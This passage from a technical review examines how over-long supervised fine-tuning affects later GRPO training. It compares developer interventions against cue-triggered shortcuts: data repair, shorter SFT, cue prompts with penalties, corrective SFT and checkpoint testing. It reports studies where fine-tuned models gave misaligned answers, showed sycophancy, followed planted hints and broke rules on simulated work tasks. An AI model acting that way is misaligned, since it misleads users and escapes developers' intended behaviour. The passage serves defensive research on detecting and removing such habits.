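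Pass@64 was much less informative in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, which trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for 1.0 to 5.8 passes through its SFT data, then applied the same GRPO to each checkpoint. Pass@64 before GRPO stayed between 89.7% and 93.2%. With more SFT, average accuracy rose from 15.1% to 18.7%, but the best pass@10 during GRPO fell from 80.6% to 48.1%.

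Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was a better predictor of results after GRPO. It fell by almost half as SFT continued, and lower entropy generally went with worse results, though not at every checkpoint. The size of the harm is uncertain, because a separate evaluation after GRPO, with 128 answers per problem, found a much smaller gap in pass@10 (59.7% versus 55.3%). In a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, longer SFT did not harm the result. That model already solved 35–41% of problems on the first attempt, so GRPO had plenty of successes and failures to compare.

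Entropy before RLVR also doesn't reliably predict accuracy after it when comparing students trained by different methods. Acikgoz and colleagues found that some SFT students had higher entropy than distilled students before RLVR but lower accuracy after it.

These measures predict accuracy, and a model with a high pass@64 could still have a strong shortcut. A closer equivalent for shortcuts would be the chance that a model gives the intended answer at least once in many attempts when the cue is present. This measure should help show whether GRPO has any intended answers to reinforce, but the studies of predictors did not test it.

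### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can try to prevent a shortcut, correct it in a later stage or at least detect it. The options differ in what the developer has to know and how much training they have to repeat.

| Intervention | Knowledge needed | Stages to run again | Evidence on unwanted habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the SFT data | The pattern in the data | SFT and everything after it | Strong immediately after SFT |
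| Shorten SFT | None | SFT and everything after it | Very limited |
| Add the cue to later prompts and reward other behaviour | The cue and how to recognise the behaviour | The later stage | Mixed, mostly from planted habits |
| Add corrective SFT at the end | The cue or the subject of the bad data | None | Good, but rarely after RL |
| Test every checkpoint with the cue | The cue | None | Detects shortcuts but does not remove them |

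#### Repairing the SFT data

There is strong evidence that balancing or removing the relevant SFT examples prevents shortcuts, since doing so changed several of Tülu 3's habits. But this is expensive for a developer who finds the problem late, because they have to repeat SFT and every stage after it.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method that does not require knowing the pattern in advance. They fine-tune a model normally and find the strongest direction in each set of weight changes. They then discard that model and fine-tune again from the start, removing the part of each update that lies along those directions.

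In fine-tuning on insecure code, the method reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to zero while keeping 98% of performance on the training task. Ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other topics by 13.7 percentage points, and the method cut that rise to 6.1 points.

The method doubles the fine-tuning work and assumes that the unwanted pattern dominates the weight changes. A dataset like Tülu 3's, with many sources and many small shortcuts, seems less likely to satisfy this assumption. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured misalignment on general questions, so they may have missed misbehaviour that appears only with a coding prompt. They also did not apply DPO or RL afterwards.

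The main objection to repairing SFT data is that some habits don't come from that data. Several models already showed some sycophancy before SFT, and RL created a new habit of needless web searches.

#### Shortening SFT

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model EvoLM-4B on the same maths data for either 2 or 32 passes. With 32 passes, its average score was slightly higher before RL (10.0 instead of 9.1) but lower afterwards (14.9 instead of 17.0). *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that stronger SFT checkpoints could score well below weaker ones after RL. It proposes weighting parts of the SFT data differently to compensate for the difference between the source of the SFT answers and the model being trained, which will learn from its own answers during RL.

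Shorter SFT takes less compute, but the model may also learn fewer useful skills. Some developers try to avoid this by moving more of the learning into midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA midtraining recipe that uses hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly code repositories and records of software changes. For one model, this raised accuracy on a set of real programming problems from 60.7% to 64.5% after identical SFT. The paper argues that the approach should help preserve later gains from RL, but its main comparisons stop after SFT.

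A developer who has already trained for too long may be able to repair the model. Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of the 32-pass model with those of the model before SFT, then restored a small set of overconfident neurons to their original values. The model's average score dropped to 5.4 before RL but rose to 17.5 after it.

Averaging might also weaken a shortcut, since it halves the changes that SFT made. In the party experiment, halving the changes from a second round of SFT brought back part of the earlier preference. But averaging weakens useful behaviours too, and Liu and colleagues did not measure shortcuts.

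The main objection to shortening SFT is that a model may learn a shortcut early. Emergent misalignment is an exception because it often appeared late in fine-tuning, so stopping early avoided it. For shortcuts in general, the expected benefit of shortening SFT is only an inference from how often GRPO would sample an intended answer.

#### Adding the cue to later prompts

The most direct way to correct a shortcut is to train on prompts that contain the cue, with a reward that penalises the shortcut. This approach removed anywhere from none to nearly all of the planted hint-following, and it reduced rule-breaking on simulated work tasks without eliminating it. Penalising needless tool calls prevented a habit from forming, but that experiment did not test whether the penalty could remove an existing habit.

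The developer needs suitable prompts and a reliable way to recognise the behaviour. Sampling can also take a lot of compute when the shortcut is strong. To get 1,000 groups of eight answers that include answers both with and without the shortcut, a developer using GRPO would need to sample about 1,750 groups at a shortcut rate of 90%, 13,000 at 99% and 125,000 at 99.9%.

A short round of corrective SFT could come before GRPO. If it lowered the shortcut rate from 99.9% to 90%, GRPO could then run with far fewer wasted groups. This combination fits the evidence on both methods, but the experiments on hints and political preferences did not test it.

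The main objection is that the new prompts may cover too few versions of the cue. A model could stop writing code in response to "elucidate" but still write it in response to "expound". Similarly, RLHF on chat prompts corrected misbehaviour in conversations but not in agent tasks.

#### Corrective SFT at the end

Corrective SFT has the best record of changing established behaviour. It removed most hint-following, made every partisan model neutral and eliminated most emergent misalignment. The dispatcher experiment suggests that a few clear examples can be enough when the rest of the data is neutral. However, those examples were part of the last round of SFT and overrode a motive learned in midtraining, so this is only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

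Most of these experiments also applied the correction directly after SFT. Applying it at the end of a full pipeline could undo some of the gains from RL. In the grammar experiment, SFT after GRPO pushed the average reward below that of the original model. The ten-point drop in the RL-trained student is another reason for caution, although that came from distillation.

Training on the model's own answers might reduce the damage, since this on-policy data caused less forgetting than answers written by people. If a shortcut appears only with formal wording, a developer could ask the model each question in plain wording, then train it to give the same answer to the formal version. The experiments on forgetting support this idea but did not test it.

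The main objection is that some of the behaviour may remain on prompts unlike the corrective examples. The corrective data can also introduce a new shortcut, for the same reasons as any other SFT data. Whichever method developers use, they have to repeat the earlier ability tests as well as the test for the shortcut.

#### Testing every checkpoint with the cue

This option takes the least compute when the cue is known. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 questions in a formal and a plain version, and the model writes code for 60% of the formal versions and 20% of the plain ones. If the answers are independent, the margin of error on the 40-point difference is about 4 points. Testing the SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints would take 6,000 short answers, a tenth of the number sampled in one GRPO run of the party experiment.

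The developer should repeat the test after every stage, because Lu and colleagues' matched models diverged as soon as the next stage began. The developer should also test what the model does, because the dispatcher models' choices changed while their statements about the charter stayed the same.

The main objection to the test is that it finds only shortcuts someone already suspects. An automated search for unknown cues takes much more computation. With the usual settings of the search tool that found Tülu 3's shortcuts, looking for one kind of misbehaviour can take up to 108,000 prompts. A developer could run such a search at the SFT checkpoint, where repairs take less work, and reuse the cues it finds at every later stage. They would still need another search at the end to find shortcuts that DPO or RL had created.
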